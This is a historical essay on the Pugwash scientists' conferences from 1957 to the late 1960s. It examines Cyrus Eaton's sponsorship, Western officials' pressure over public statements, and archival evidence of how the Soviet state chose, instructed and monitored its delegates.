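Eaton was an obstacle to the trust that Rabinowitch wanted. He had supplied staff as well as money. His assistant Betty Royon and her staff typed late papers through the night, handled nearly 1,000 pages at the second conference alone, and compiled the proceedings afterwards. But Eaton also ran his own summer gatherings at Pugwash under the same name, and he talked to reporters as if the scientists were his. In a television interview in May 1958, he said that the American government's surveillance of its own citizens went further than the Gestapo's had. Newspapers easily mistook his opinions for those of the conferences.

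The Continuing Committee discussed Eaton repeatedly over three days in June 1960. Its members feared his influence with the press and officials, and Powell wanted to avoid a formal break. But the two Soviet members saw little to worry about. Topchiev thought a good press officer could correct any false impressions, and said that as host of the coming Moscow conference he could not leave Eaton off the guest list.

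To look less pro-Soviet in the United States, the committee agreed to take the secretarial work away from Royon, an American office manager. It chose to replace her with Vladimir Pavlichenko, the Soviet members' interpreter, whom Sachse identifies as a KGB man. The Senate staff would have made much of this decision had they known about it.

That summer American scientists began to withdraw from the Moscow conference, which was scheduled during a presidential election campaign, and Rotblat postponed it until after the vote. Wiesner told an emergency meeting in London on 10 September that his colleagues were afraid of attacks at home. Those present also decided that Pauling should stay away. Dodd's subcommittee, which was also accusing the scientists' committee, was threatening Pauling with prosecution because he would not name the people who had helped him collect signatures for a petition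 against nuclear tests. Topchiev had asked for a message of support for Pauling, but the scientists' committee would not send one because it was concerned about its respectability in Washington.

Three days later the news agency UPI quoted Eaton as saying that "his" scientists would meet in Moscow because the State Department would not admit Chinese physicists to the United States. The committee's three American members, Rabinowitch, the nuclear chemist Harrison Brown and the geneticist Bentley Glass, replied in a letter to the newspapers. FAS's *Arms Control Debate Highlights UN General Assembly* (1960) reprinted it in full. They wrote that the conferences belonged to a committee of three Americans, three Britons and three Soviets, and that Eaton had never tried to influence the programme or the guest list. He could come to Moscow as a guest, but not as a sponsor or an active participant.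 They said they had accepted a Soviet invitation because the first five conferences had met in the West, and nobody had yet looked into holding one in the United States.

The letter presented the finances favourably. It correctly stressed that the committee had raised most of the money for the 1958 conference in Austria from donors other than Eaton, but American participants had needed $24,000 in donations for their fares, and $10,000 of that came from him. The letter also answered only the charge that a friend of Khrushchev controlled the conferences, and did not discuss the more serious charge that the Soviet government controlled the Soviet delegates.

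American Pugwash did not completely stop taking money from Eaton either. Its accounts for September 1962 show 1,200 dollars from him among the 35,805 it then held, and his wife gave 500 dollars in 1963. In 1967 an officer of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, which helped to raise funds, asked Eaton for 10,000 dollars towards a conference at Ronneby in Sweden. The early sums were too small to buy influence, and the group was short of cash because most of the roughly thirty foundations it approached in 1963 had turned it down.

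Eaton came to believe that anti-communists had captured Pugwash. In 1966 he wrote to the American group that "aggressively anti-communist" scientists, some connected with the CIA, had grown more numerous and influential at every conference. Feld, an MIT physicist who by then chaired the group, thought this absurd.

### Private but not secret

The scientists also kept the sessions closed as a precaution. They coined the phrase "private but not secret" at the 1959 conference in Baden, near Vienna, where reporters were pestering participants for interviews. The proceedings went to everyone in the Pugwash network and to heads of government, but not to the press. The Senate staff complained about the copy sent to Khrushchev, but Western leaders received copies under the same practice.

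The organisers came to prefer closed sessions after trying a public one. In December 1957 the committee planned small private conferences for scientists with influence on their governments and large public ones to warn the world. The 1958 meeting in Kitzbühel and Vienna was the first large public conference. Soviet and Chinese newspapers covered it at length, Western newspapers paid it little attention, and Eaton took every chance to speak publicly. The public format therefore gave communist governments the publicity that the accusers feared and did very little for the Western scientists.

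Topchiev and Skobeltsyn had no troublesome press at home and found it hard to see why their Western colleagues cared so much about privacy. But they accepted it in September 1960, when Wiesner and the others made clear that the Americans would not come otherwise. At the Moscow conference that winter, nobody could issue publicity without consulting the committee. The Soviet hosts kept Eaton quiet with the help of their own censorship.

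The accusers saw the closed meetings as concealment, although meeting in private had reduced what Soviet newspapers could report. But the scientists did not keep everything private, because the Continuing Committee kept issuing public statements.

### What the officials hoped to get

Western governments were at first hostile to the meetings but later became interested in managing them. Eisenhower's science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, listened to what he called a "hard sell" from Rabinowitch in March 1960 and said he was not at all sure of the conferences' value. The British government at first regarded them as communist fronts. It was still undecided in 1959, but then asked John Cockcroft, a physicist at the Atomic Energy Authority, to assemble a scientifically strong and politically reliable team for Moscow. The Foreign Office later supported the two 1962 conferences in Cambridge and London.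 According to Sachse, it also tried to influence who belonged to the British group and what its members would say.

In September 1963 the Foreign Office asked which Americans were going to that year's conference in Dubrovnik, Yugoslavia, and whether Washington intended to plant official views there. The British embassy replied that American officials were "very relaxed" about the meeting. They did hope the scientists would leave disarmament alone and turn to less controversial subjects, such as helping poorer countries develop.

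If the Foreign Office had got its way, the British delegates would have resembled the Soviet delegates the Senate staff described, who were picked for reliability and spoke from a brief. Planting official views would have corrected the imbalance between the two sides by making the Western delegates less free.

The State Department kept a greater distance. British officials learned in February 1965 that it sent no official representative to Pugwash so that it could more easily disown a meeting that went badly. They also learned that it "discreetly" briefed American participants beforehand. The department wanted the conferences to become more scientific and less political, and had considered cutting off funds if they kept producing anti-Western statements. In the early 1960s it had also barred scientists on the arms control agency's advisory board from holding separate American–Soviet talks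 under Pugwash's name (Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues 2019, *Article Review Forum No. 852*).

Evangelista and colleagues note that American delegates at times kept in touch with the White House because it made foreign colleagues take them more seriously. Khrushchev was unhappy that Pugwash only talked and that American decision-makers and their advisers were not part of it. This weakened the scientists' argument that their independence proved nobody was manipulating them, since a Soviet visitor who wanted to reach Washington had less use for an independent professor than for a presidential adviser.

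Others in Pugwash feared American influence more than Soviet influence. When the leadership considered starting a journal in 1962, its British press officer, Wayland Young, asked whether an American publisher would be more open to political pressure than a British one. In the American group, Harrison Brown and the physicist Frederick Seitz, both prominent in the National Academy of Sciences, wanted some influence over how American participants behaved politically. Rabinowitch was confident that the Academy would fail to keep out "leftists" such as Pauling or fierce opponents of the Vietnam War.

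### Karlovy Vary

The scientists and the White House disagreed over whether President Johnson should send greetings to the Pugwash conference at Karlovy Vary in September 1964. Kennedy had sent them to earlier conferences, and Johnson had sent them to one in India that January. Such messages had become part of the opening ceremony, and Kraft and colleagues treat them as a sign that governments took Pugwash seriously. Wiesner and Doty's request for a new message reached Washington on 13 September in the US Embassy in Czechoslovakia's *Telegram Containing Message from the Pugwash Conference* (1964). McGeorge Bundy, Johnson's national security adviser, replied that Pugwash would survive without the "banality" of another official greeting.

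Bundy did not mention the State Department's advice that a message might bring criticism from Congress in an election year. The senator most likely to attack was Dodd, whom Johnson knew well. As Senate majority leader, Johnson had enlisted Dodd's help in a procedural fight in 1959 and rewarded him with a leading role on the Internal Security Subcommittee. Johnson's remark that Dodd could destroy him seems to come from a telephone call in May 1965, eight months after the refusal and six months after he had won the presidency by a landslide. The remark is good evidence that his fear lasted, but not proof of why he refused in September.

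Johnson had other reasons to keep away. He thought scientists belonged in his programme of domestic reform and resented their advice on foreign policy, and many people active in Pugwash were soon trying to stop his war in Vietnam. The State Department had based its advice on domestic politics, so Johnson's silence was not a punishment for the conference's statements about NATO.

The Continuing Committee's press release about the multilateral force made matters worse. The accusers could see Soviet manipulation in it, but *Confronting the German Problem* (Kraft 2020) offers another explanation. European scientists had long felt that Americans, Soviets and Britons dominated the discussions, and from 1959 some of them met separately in Geneva. In March 1963 sixteen scientists from twelve countries met there to discuss a paper by a Dutch and a Polish colleague on a zone of disarmament in Europe.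 An East German and a West German physicist agreed to write jointly about their divided country. Sharp criticism of the Western alliance first appeared in a Pugwash statement that autumn in Dubrovnik and returned at Karlovy Vary. West Europeans who expected a war to be fought where they lived had their own reasons to dislike a plan for a new nuclear fleet.

Kraft's account clears Moscow only in part. East Europeans, especially Poles and Czechoslovaks, pressed hardest for Pugwash to take up the German question. The Geneva meeting also asked for conferences in places that East Germans could reach. NATO countries would not admit East Germans, so most conferences between 1962 and 1967 were held in communist or neutral states. This was a reasonable response to the travel ban, but it gave communist governments more chances to act as hosts. Pugwash's leaders became concerned about the East Europeans'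 growing dominance in a study group on European security and closed the group in 1968, partly for that reason.

Feld sent the Karlovy Vary papers to the State Department, as he did after every conference. Llewellyn Thompson, the department's senior specialist on the Soviet Union, replied on 1 December. He called the conference a "one-sided endorsement of Soviet policies", said its statement served Soviet propaganda, and was now "extremely dubious" that the whole exercise was useful. Ten days later Herbert Scoville, an assistant director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, made the same complaint more mildly. Scoville's letter should have worried Feld more than Thompson's, because the agency existed to promote the kind of agreement Pugwash wanted.

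Feld told Wiesner that Thompson's criticism was unfair and showed "unexpected hostility, if not paranoia". Others in the American group responded to its substance. Glass denied that the Russians had twisted the Americans' views and thought the State and Defense Departments were overestimating domestic support for the fleet. Franklin Long, a Cornell chemist, conceded that the statement had been rather hard on the American position but did not think the matter serious. Glass had a strong case, because that same December Johnson stopped pressing the allies to accept the fleet, which the American scientists had opposed at Karlovy Vary shortly before.

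On 31 December Feld replied to Ambassador Thompson, urging him to stop seeing Pugwash almost entirely as part of a propaganda duel. The Soviets might now and then gain a small advantage, he wrote, but this was "a small price to pay" for talking to some of the best minds and most influential scientists in Eastern Europe.

The scientists' central argument was that a contact can be worth having even if the other side also benefits. That reasoning is sound but incomplete, because the loss Feld was weighing fell mainly on others. The State Department had to defend the multilateral force to allies who could now cite American scientists against it, while the scientists had the benefit of the conversations. Feld also asked Thompson to trust that those conversations were valuable, because the non-attribution rule kept most of the evidence hidden.

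The most telling criticism came from a friend of Pugwash, the physicist Alvin Weinberg. In January 1965 he advised Feld not to dismiss the State Department so quickly, and reminded him that at one conference the Russians had "relentlessly and skillfully presented their viewpoint and insisted on their wording". The Senate staff had made much the same allegation in 1961 without access to the sessions. Weinberg's letter shows that anti-communists had not simply invented the charge, though it does not show that such pressure was routine.

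Weinberg thought Pugwash was most useful when scientists could try out ideas that officials were discussing but had not yet adopted. They could do this only if the State Department remained interested. His position lay between Feld's and Thompson's, since he wanted officials to contribute ideas to the meetings without dictating the results.

### Venice as a test

The next conference met in Venice in April 1965. Rotblat expected the Russians to ask for a public statement on Vietnam. He didn't object to one, but wondered whether it would harm Pugwash too much in the United States. He also wanted to try again to get a message from Johnson. After the snub at Karlovy Vary, he thought, people would take a second silence to mean that the American establishment had withdrawn its support. The Italian government, a NATO ally, was more supportive. Two of its members addressed the opening session, to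 which the organisers had invited outside guests and the press (Pugwash 1965).

Feld went to Venice believing that many people in Washington regarded the conference as a test. He told Rabinowitch afterwards that he had taken a much more "establishment" line than usual, and that the Soviets ought to consider the political problems Americans faced when they got home. He also remarked that the public statements caused problems for the Soviet scientists. Rubinson finds no sign that Feld passed this remark on to the State Department, although it would have supported his case, because if the statements got the Soviet scientists into trouble at home, they had presumably not dictated every word.

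Thompson was not satisfied, and wrote on 23 April that the Venice statements criticised the United States too much and the Soviet Union not at all. He added that the government would probably not look on the meetings with sympathy in future unless Pugwash dropped such statements or made them more balanced. Dropping them was the more realistic option, because a Soviet delegate could hardly have signed a balanced statement, which would have had to criticise Soviet policy.

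The conference at Addis Ababa at the end of 1965 was about science in developing countries, the kind of harmless topic that Washington had wanted two years earlier. Johnson again sent no greeting. In January 1966 Feld complained to the State Department that a message would have been highly appropriate for a conference with so little controversial content. The White House's refusal suggests that the statements on NATO and Vietnam were not the only obstacle to regaining Johnson's support.

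By then Feld had grown pessimistic about what his government would tolerate. When an MIT colleague, Y. T. Li, proposed a study group of American and Chinese scientists in 1966, Feld found the idea extremely interesting but expected officials to oppose any group that assumed Americans and communists shared some long-term interests. He thought the State Department tended to see itself as the bearer of the true religion and its opponents as the devil's representatives. He suggested France, Denmark, Romania or Canada as possible hosts for the group.

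### Bacon for the Soviet delegates

In September 1967 Steven Muller, a political scientist at Cornell, wrote an assessment of Pugwash for its American leaders. He warned that it would lose all its value to everybody if people came to think of it only as a communist front. He blamed this risk on the Russians' habit of using the conferences to denounce American policy. He suggested that the Americans discuss the problem "very frankly" with the Soviets before the next conference, and that the organisers confine polemics to a single full session so that the working groups, where the most productive exchanges took place, could get on with their prepared papers.

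Muller's memorandum was the most useful reply to the propaganda charge from anyone in the American group's circle. He accepted that the problem was real and separated the part of a conference that served Soviet publicity from the part that served arms control. It is unclear whether the leaders acted on his advice.

Three months later Foy Kohler, a deputy under secretary of state, complained to Rabinowitch about a "one-sided" statement that the Continuing Committee had issued at Ronneby. Kohler understood that the Americans saw such texts as "bacon" for the Soviets to bring home. Soviet delegates had to justify the trip to their superiors, and could show them a published criticism of American policy. Kohler thought this benefit did not justify the damage to the conferences' reputation, and he advised Rabinowitch to give up "this ancillary propaganda exercise".

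Kohler's request was narrower than Thompson's original attack and did not require the scientists to adopt American policy or stop meeting Russians. Nor did it require them to abandon a principle, since they had decided in 1960 that they did their best work in private. Kohler was right if Soviet scientists would have come without a public statement, because the Americans were then making a needless concession. If the Soviets would have come only on condition that there was a statement, Feld was right to ask what the meetings were worth. American Pugwash scientists disagreed about that. The physicist Richard Garwin, a longtime participant, wrote in October 1967 that the conferences had "accomplished almost nothing", though he allowed that they had educated some very important people.

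Rubinson argues that the American group never properly answered the accusation that Pugwash served Soviet propaganda. It said only that the propaganda did not matter, which may have been rational but could not persuade officials who counted every Soviet gain as an American loss. His judgment fits Feld's letter to Thompson, but it is less fair to Glass, who replied directly about the multilateral force, and to Muller, who proposed a remedy. Feld could also be specific when the accusation concerned named people. In 1966, after hearing a rumour that communists had taken over Pugwash in Italy, he went through the speakers at a meeting there one by one. He vouched for several of the Italians, described another as politically well to the left of himself, and called a Polish intellectual certainly a communist.

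The scientists took more seriously the opposite accusation, that they served Western governments. After newspapers disclosed in 1967 that the CIA had secretly funded many private organisations, Feld wrote that he would be "vastly disturbed" by any tendency to use Pugwash as a front for official policy. Their greater concern is understandable, because the Americans already knew that Soviet delegates answered to a government, but secret American funding would have destroyed their own claim to independence.

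The events of 1960 suggest that the Americans might have bargained harder over the statements. Topchiev gave up publicity that year because he wanted to reach people who would soon be advising a president. By 1965 Johnson would not even send a greeting, so an American's threat to stay away unless the statements stopped would have carried much less weight. The administration was asking the scientists to restrain their Soviet colleagues while taking away the access to Washington that had made those colleagues willing to compromise.

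## How the Soviet state chose and instructed its delegates

The Americans in Pugwash who bargained with Topchiev could only guess at his orders from Moscow. Historians have since read many of those orders and the reports he wrote afterward. In *Party, Peers, Publicity*, Fabian Lüscher (2020) uses the files of the Soviet Pugwash committee and scientists' personal papers to trace the Soviet delegation from 1955 to 1960. These records are the best available test of the charges that Moscow controlled its delegates and used the meetings for propaganda.

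### Permission to travel

The Soviet state supervised scientists' foreign contacts long before Pugwash. In 1946 the international union of chemists invited the Soviet Academy to nominate a vice-president. At least four levels of officials endorsed the proposal before the party's Central Committee approved the candidate, Aleksandr Nesmeyanov, as da Silva Neto and Kojevnikov recount in *Socialist Internationalism and Science Diplomacy Across the Iron Curtain*. The head of the chemical industry had vouched that Nesmeyanov knew none of its military secrets. Two years later, Soviet astronomers went to a congress in Zurich with written "policy instructions" to oppose any use of it for "reactionary political purposes", try to make Russian an official language, and prepare the way for observatories in other Soviet republics to join separately.

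The orders show that the Soviet state treated any scientist it sent abroad as its representative. If astronomers also received such orders, the orders alone cannot show that Moscow regarded Pugwash as a special operation.

Secrecy rules further restricted physicists. Lezina explains in *Soviet state security and the regime of secrecy* that the secret police had to approve clearances for top-secret work. From 1948 the rules also forbade anyone with access to secrets to have any contact with foreigners outside official duties. A physicist with such access could legally talk to Americans only if the state had made it part of his job, so he could not attend a conference "representing nobody but ourselves", in Rotblat's phrase.

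Party officials could also find out what a scientist said in private. In December 1957 the chairman of the KGB sent Vladimir Kirillin, at the Central Committee, a report on the theoretical physicist Lev Landau. The report, reproduced in Bukovsky Archive's *Landau on Hungary and Bolshevik fascism* (2017), described Landau's admiration for the Hungarian insurgents of 1956 and ten years of anti-Soviet remarks. Kirillin had asked for it, but the covering letter does not give his reason. Kirillin, also a physicist, took over the Soviet Pugwash group after Topchiev died in December 1962.

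The Academy proposed Pugwash delegations, sometimes with the Foreign Ministry's help. In the summer of 1955, a vice-president of the Academy and a deputy foreign minister proposed four scientists for a meeting in London on the Russell–Einstein Manifesto. The Presidium of the Central Committee, the small group that ran the party and the country, approved them without objection. It had also approved Skobeltsyn's cautious reply to Russell's draft of the manifesto.

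Once the party had agreed, the Academy's governing board issued written directives telling the delegation what to argue, propose and oppose. After the conference, the head of the delegation reported to the board, and Topchiev often reported to the Central Committee as well. The titles of the surviving directives name only the Academy, but Lüscher treats them as the party's instructions because the party controlled the Academy's decisions about Pugwash.

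### The four delegates of 1957

For the first Pugwash conference the Presidium approved Topchiev, Skobeltsyn, the biophysicist Aleksandr Kuzin and the interpreter Vladimir Pavlichenko. Russell had invited the physicist Petr Kapitsa and another scientist, Nikolai Nuzhdin, but Moscow stopped both from going, according to Doubravka Olšáková's *Czechoslovak Ambitions and Soviet Politics* (2020). Kapitsa did take part in the Moscow conference of 1960, so the state was evidently more willing to let him meet Western physicists at home than in Canada.

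The Soviet Academy's role in choosing participants for the 1957 Nova Scotia conference was no secret. Anne Eaton (1957), who helped Cyrus Eaton entertain the guests, mentioned it in a letter to her father, *anne eaton on 1957 conference*. She also wrote that nobody there represented anything but himself, which is hard to reconcile with the Academy having selected the Soviet participants.

She saw Pavlichenko as Topchiev's secretary and interpreter, a plump young man who smiled and showed people snapshots of his wife and children. Lüscher writes that he was also monitoring the meeting for the KGB. Because Lüscher cites two earlier histories but no KGB file, and later calls Pavlichenko an informant, it remains unclear whether Pavlichenko was a career officer at the time.

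An interpreter was well placed to watch a delegation because he heard both sides of every conversation he translated. But one man could not follow three others all day. On the first evening, Topchiev and Kuzin played croquet with their hosts while Pavlichenko stayed behind to interpret for other guests. Skobeltsyn could also talk to Rabinowitch without him, because the two had gone to the same school in St Petersburg and both spoke Russian.

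In 1960 Pavlichenko and a co-author also published a popular book in Moscow whose title translates as "Pugwash Is Peace". An undated participants' list, *Members of the Conference*, includes him in the same delegation as Kirillin and the aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev. It gives his address as the Academy of Sciences, so a Western scientist who looked him up would have concluded that he worked there.

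### How Moscow publicised the first conference

Moscow's main propaganda effort began after the delegates came home. Andrei Gromyko, the foreign minister, pointed out to the Central Committee that a growing international movement of scientists was calling for an end to nuclear tests. He argued that scientists' "authoritative opinion" greatly influenced the public, and that the party should use it to reinforce its own demand for disarmament.

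On 2 August 1957 the Central Committee agreed and ordered extensive press coverage of Pugwash. It also ordered that a large conference on banning nuclear weapons be held in the Soviet Union as soon as possible. The Soviet scientists who had been to Canada were to promote this conference among their new Western contacts.

The Academy's copy of a statement for scientists to sign is dated 3 August, the day after the decision. By 13 August it had 198 signatures. The five-page text supported the government's latest proposal, a halt to nuclear tests without inspection, and mentioned Pugwash as a step in the right direction. Three days later *Pravda* carried an article by Topchiev on the nuclear danger, and *Izvestiya* carried an almost identical one by Skobeltsyn.

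On 6 September more than 2,000 scientists and scholars gathered in the House of Unions in Moscow. The opening speaker, Nikolai Semenov, had won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry the year before. He said Soviet scientists were happy to find that their government shared their view of atomic weapons. The meeting's resolution called for disarmament and also mentioned that summer's successful tests of Soviet intercontinental missiles.

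This episode supports the propaganda charge better than any other. The Senate staff of 1961 had to infer Moscow's intentions from friendly articles in the Soviet press, but Lüscher can name the minister who proposed the campaign and the day the party approved it. Within a month of the first conference, the party was also using the delegates' friendships with Westerners for publicity, as the accusers feared. Rabinowitch had no way of knowing that the Central Committee had ordered the Soviet press coverage when he published an optimistic account of it in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that November.

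But Gromyko was proposing to exploit a movement that already existed, which counts against the idea that Moscow had created Pugwash for this purpose. The statement's signatories were Soviet, as were most of the people in the hall. The campaign was mainly a way to tell Soviet readers that eminent foreigners agreed with their government. It did not change what the Western participants had said or signed.

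Khrushchev used later conferences in much the same way. On 31 May 1958 he sent a letter of thanks for the second conference's papers (Russell archives catalogue, BRACERS, *Record Detail for 117220*). In it he also praised, "in this connection", his government's decision to stop testing. The government had announced this in March, too early for the conference to have prompted it.

In December 1959, according to BRACERS's *Record Detail for 117358*, Khrushchev thanked Cyrus Eaton for the papers of a specialised conference on chemical and biological weapons. He said the scientists' efforts would help to bring about "total and complete disarmament", then the main Soviet slogan. BRACERS's *Record Detail for 117449* (2014) shows that Topchiev sent Russell, Pugwash's chairman, a *Pravda* clipping of the reply, so he did not try to hide such publicity from him.

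### Directives for Lac Beauport, Kitzbühel and Baden

The Soviet delegation to the second conference, at Lac Beauport in Quebec in the spring of 1958, carried twelve pages of directives. Its most important task was to "mobilize scientists" for a ban on atomic and hydrogen weapons and an end to testing. It was to open with a statement about Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, which the Soviet Union had launched the previous October. The delegates were to say that the satellite had begun a new era in which mankind had to choose between peaceful coexistence and nuclear war. The argument contained a threat, since the rockets used to launch satellites could also carry warheads to the United States.

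The directives also set out a scientific position for the delegates, who were to stress that fallout from weapons could cause cancer, leukaemia and genetic damage, but maintain that civilian reactors and stocks of nuclear material posed no danger. Six months earlier, a tank of radioactive waste had exploded at the secret Mayak plant in the Urals. Whether or not the delegates knew about the accident, the instruction weakens Rotblat's argument that physicists could trust each other's scientific integrity. One of the men who received it, Kuzin, specialised in the biological effects of radiation.

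For the third conference, in Kitzbühel and Vienna that September, the directives were more openly political. American troops had landed in Lebanon in July, and the delegates were to get the conference to condemn American and British "armed aggression" in the Middle East. They failed, since the Vienna Declaration did not condemn the landing. The delegates were also to make "propaganda of the achievements of Soviet science and technics". In Soviet usage "propaganda" could mean publicity, so the phrase is less incriminating than it looks in English.

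The directives for Baden in the summer of 1959 dealt with the test ban talks under way in Geneva. The delegation was to "insist on fastest, permanent, general and total cessation" of nuclear tests. It was also to "dismantle the unjustified objections" of the Americans and British, who doubted that the proposed controls could detect explosions underground or at high altitude.

These doubts were partly technical, and a Soviet geophysicist might well have thought the Americans had a point, but under these orders he could hardly have said so in a full session. Rotblat later described the Baden discussions as very heated, with Americans and Soviets blaming each other for the deadlock in Geneva.

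On matters the directives covered, the Senate staff were largely right that Soviet delegates could not change their position in the formal sessions. But Lüscher cautions that the directives show little about how much freedom the delegates had in practice. Hardly any record survives of the private conversations, where delegates had the best chance to depart from their instructions.

### What Topchiev told his superiors

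Topchiev had been a party member since 1932 and a deputy minister for higher education under Stalin. The party trusted him to travel and write the reports because he was politically reliable. The reports are valuable because the Americans never expected to read them, but Topchiev wanted permission for his next trip, which may have influenced what he wrote.

In August 1957 he told the Academy's board that participants in the Nova Scotia meeting had disagreed fiercely about politics, especially the Americans and the Soviets. He added that scientists from different systems could find "a common language" on the vital interests of mankind. Anne Eaton had written that the same meeting had "no ideological soap boxes", although she mentioned that East and West differed even on technical points such as radiation hazards.

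Both may have been describing the same arguments to different readers. Topchiev's superiors might have asked what he had conceded if he had reported easy agreement with the Americans, and they would have had no reason to send him again if he had reported only quarrels.

Lüscher finds this mixture in one report after another. He calls it "speaking bolshevik", the historian Stephen Kotkin's phrase for using party language to show loyalty. At Kitzbühel, for example, Topchiev read out a welcome telegram from Khrushchev, and some Western scientists took it as proof that the Soviet delegates merely repeated their government's position. Topchiev told the Academy that his delegation had persuaded them that the telegram instead showed how much influence Soviet scientists had on the government. This explanation would have pleased both the Academy and the Western scientists, but the report does not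 show whether the Western scientists believed it.

Topchiev also reported that the Soviet view had prevailed over strong opposition in the drafting of the Vienna Declaration. He was at least partly boasting. Rubinson traces the declaration to eleven points of common belief that Rabinowitch had drafted, and Anne Eaton's letter confirms that they were based on a paper by Rabinowitch and that everyone agreed on them in 1957. Topchiev may not have invented the whole claim, since Alvin Weinberg also remembered a conference at which the Russians had insisted on their wording. If the Senate staff had obtained Topchiev's report, they could have quoted it as a Soviet admission that Moscow had dictated Pugwash's best-known text.

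The public and internal accounts of the 1960 Moscow conference differ even more. The public statement said that the discussions had "proceeded in a cordial and constructive atmosphere". In its internal report, the Soviet delegation said that arguments with the Americans, and accusations by them, had shaped the conference from the start. The delegation named Paul Doty as a repeated troublemaker and assured the party that the Soviet scientists had kept to its line.

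Pugwash's organisers had an interest in giving the friendly version and the Soviet delegates in giving the hostile one, so the truth is probably somewhere between the two. Doty's reputation in this report at least suggests that the American delegates spoke up when the Soviet side lectured them.

### Topchiev as a go-between

Topchiev also carried ideas from the West to the Soviet leadership. At Lac Beauport, the Hungarian-born American physicist Leo Szilard suggested that ten to fifteen American and Soviet scientists meet unofficially to discuss disarmament. Topchiev liked the idea, and in June 1958 he proposed it to Khrushchev with the support of Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet bomb programme, and Efim Slavskii, the minister responsible for nuclear weapons.

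They attached a memorandum on subjects from troop cuts to trade. It compared the world to an atom that had split in two and argued that more scientific exchange would ease tensions. On 17 June the Presidium of the Central Committee approved the plan and told them to prepare for the visit.

The meeting did not take place that year. Szilard tried again, and on 31 August 1960 Topchiev told him that the Academy would be glad to host. American and Soviet scientists held their first separate talks after the Moscow conference that winter, and these grew into the disarmament study group that Doty later led on the American side. The Soviet delegation described the talks to the party as candid, but took care to add that it had kept to the party line there too and that the Americans had been politically biased.

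This episode is strong evidence that Topchiev did more than repeat his instructions. Szilard, an American, made the proposal, and Topchiev took it to the top of the Soviet state and found powerful supporters for it. A delegate who only repeated his instructions would have had no reason to bring the idea home. Topchiev and his supporters were not defying the party, because they asked its permission at every step.

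Topchiev handled Szilard's next message with more caution. In September 1959 Szilard sent Khrushchev a letter through Topchiev and enclosed a Pugwash paper in which he argued that the two powers should live with a balance of terror, each able to destroy the other's cities, and should agree in advance which cities could be destroyed in response to an attack. The paper was awkward to pass on because Soviet policy demanded the complete abolition of nuclear weapons.

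On 9 October Topchiev sent the papers to the Central Committee with a covering note that called Szilard's scheme "a cynical price list of cities". He advised against publishing the article in the Soviet press because the editors would have to print a sharp criticism beside it, which would not help relations with a participant in Pugwash.

The Soviet leaders therefore received an American argument that their newspapers could not print, although Topchiev had told them what to think of it. Soviet readers never saw the article. Topchiev's advice also spared Szilard a public attack. Topchiev had a practical reason to avoid a quarrel, because that same month he asked the Central Committee to approve a Pugwash conference in Moscow, which he said would be "politically advantageous for us".

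Topchiev could also use his Western contacts for an ordinary propaganda campaign. After Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane over their territory on 1 May 1960, he wrote to Rabinowitch on 24 May to condemn the flight. He sent copies to the other members of the Continuing Committee and encouraged them to protest publicly against American foreign policy.

Rabinowitch answered that he and his colleagues were very unhappy about the setback to relations resulting from "the shooting down of an American observation plane". This wording emphasized the shooting rather than the flight. Topchiev had tried to get a Western scientist to take the Soviet side, and Rabinowitch politely declined without ending the correspondence.

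### The Czechoslovak case

Soviet officials also made decisions for their allies. In July 1960 Russell invited František Šorm, the president of the Czechoslovak Academy of Sciences, to the Moscow conference, but Šorm ignored the invitation. When Soviet officials learned that Czechoslovakia might not take part, they went to the Czechoslovak party's Central Committee, forced a change of policy, and then dictated which scientists should go. At the end of the conference the Soviet, Czechoslovak and Polish academies agreed to form a group of national Pugwash committees, which Moscow could easily coordinate.

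Theodor Němec, the secretary of the Czechoslovak committee, was for many years an agent of both Czechoslovak and Soviet intelligence. Olšáková cites his file in the Czech state police archives, which is firmer evidence than anyone has produced for Pavlichenko's role in 1957.

Even so, the Czechoslovak scientists went further than their party wanted. After the Karlovy Vary conference of 1964, they proposed a peace research institute for Eastern Europe. Party officials were not interested and strongly criticised the delegation's report on the conference. At about the same time, Llewellyn Thompson complained from Washington that the conference had endorsed Soviet policy.

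The Czechoslovak party, under pressure from Moscow, then refused to let Doty, Henry Kissinger and a third Harvard professor visit Prague for talks in May 1965. The political scientist Antonín Šnejdárek warned his academy that the Americans would probably take their ideas about Germany to Poland instead. He and his colleagues kept pressing, and the party eventually agreed to resume cooperation on European security.

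This period of relative freedom ended when Soviet and allied troops invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968. Moscow ordered Šorm and the microbiologist Ivan Málek, who sat on the Continuing Committee, to stay in Prague during the following month's Pugwash conference in Nice. Němec was the only Czechoslovak who went. He defended his country's recent reforms and appealed to the principle that no state should use armed force to intervene in another's affairs, although his file gave reason to expect that he would defend the invasion.

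A year later, at a meeting in the Soviet resort of Sochi, he asked the Continuing Committee not to discuss Czechoslovakia, because it could hardly do so without touching on his country's internal affairs. Šnejdárek had emigrated to France. The authorities soon refused most members of the Czechoslovak committee permission to travel. A Polish scientist took Málek's place on the Continuing Committee.

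Němec's speech at Nice shows that even an agent could depart from Moscow's line when power at home was uncertain. But Moscow could keep Šorm or Málek at home without having to persuade them. Control over travel was more reliable than written instructions, which a delegate might ignore once abroad. It also gave every delegate who hoped to travel again a reason to obey. Olšáková concludes that Soviet control was "never total", partly because Moscow did not control Pugwash itself.

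### The Senate staff's conclusions against the records

The Senate staff were right about how the Soviet Union chose its delegates, and if anything they understated the case. FAS quoted them as writing that the Soviet government had approved the conferences. They did not know that the delegates' names went to the party's highest body or that delegates received pages of instructions.

They were also right that Moscow wanted to use Pugwash to discredit American nuclear policy and win support for its own. Gromyko's proposal and the directives leave little doubt about this intention, but the failed instruction on the Middle East shows that the delegates could not always carry it out.

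The staff's description of the delegates as high-ranking and disciplined fits Topchiev well. It fits Skobeltsyn less well because, according to Anne Eaton, he was not a party member, although he did what the party asked in August 1957. The Soviet group at the Moscow conference included Tupolev and Kurchatov's successor as head of the Institute of Atomic Energy, so the staff had good reason to mention the military establishment. But Topchiev tried to avoid outnumbering his guests. In a cable recorded in BRACERS's *Record Detail for 117418* (2014), he said that about twenty Soviet scientists would attend and asked for more participants from Britain, France and the United States.

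The records do not support the charge that the Soviet delegation imposed unanimity. In October 1956 Topchiev met Russell and Powell in the Welsh village of Chirk to discuss the planned conference. According to Topchiev's own notes, Russell said that the scientists should adopt resolutions unanimously, and that "disputed political questions" would therefore not be on the agenda. The rule gave every participant, including the Americans, a veto.

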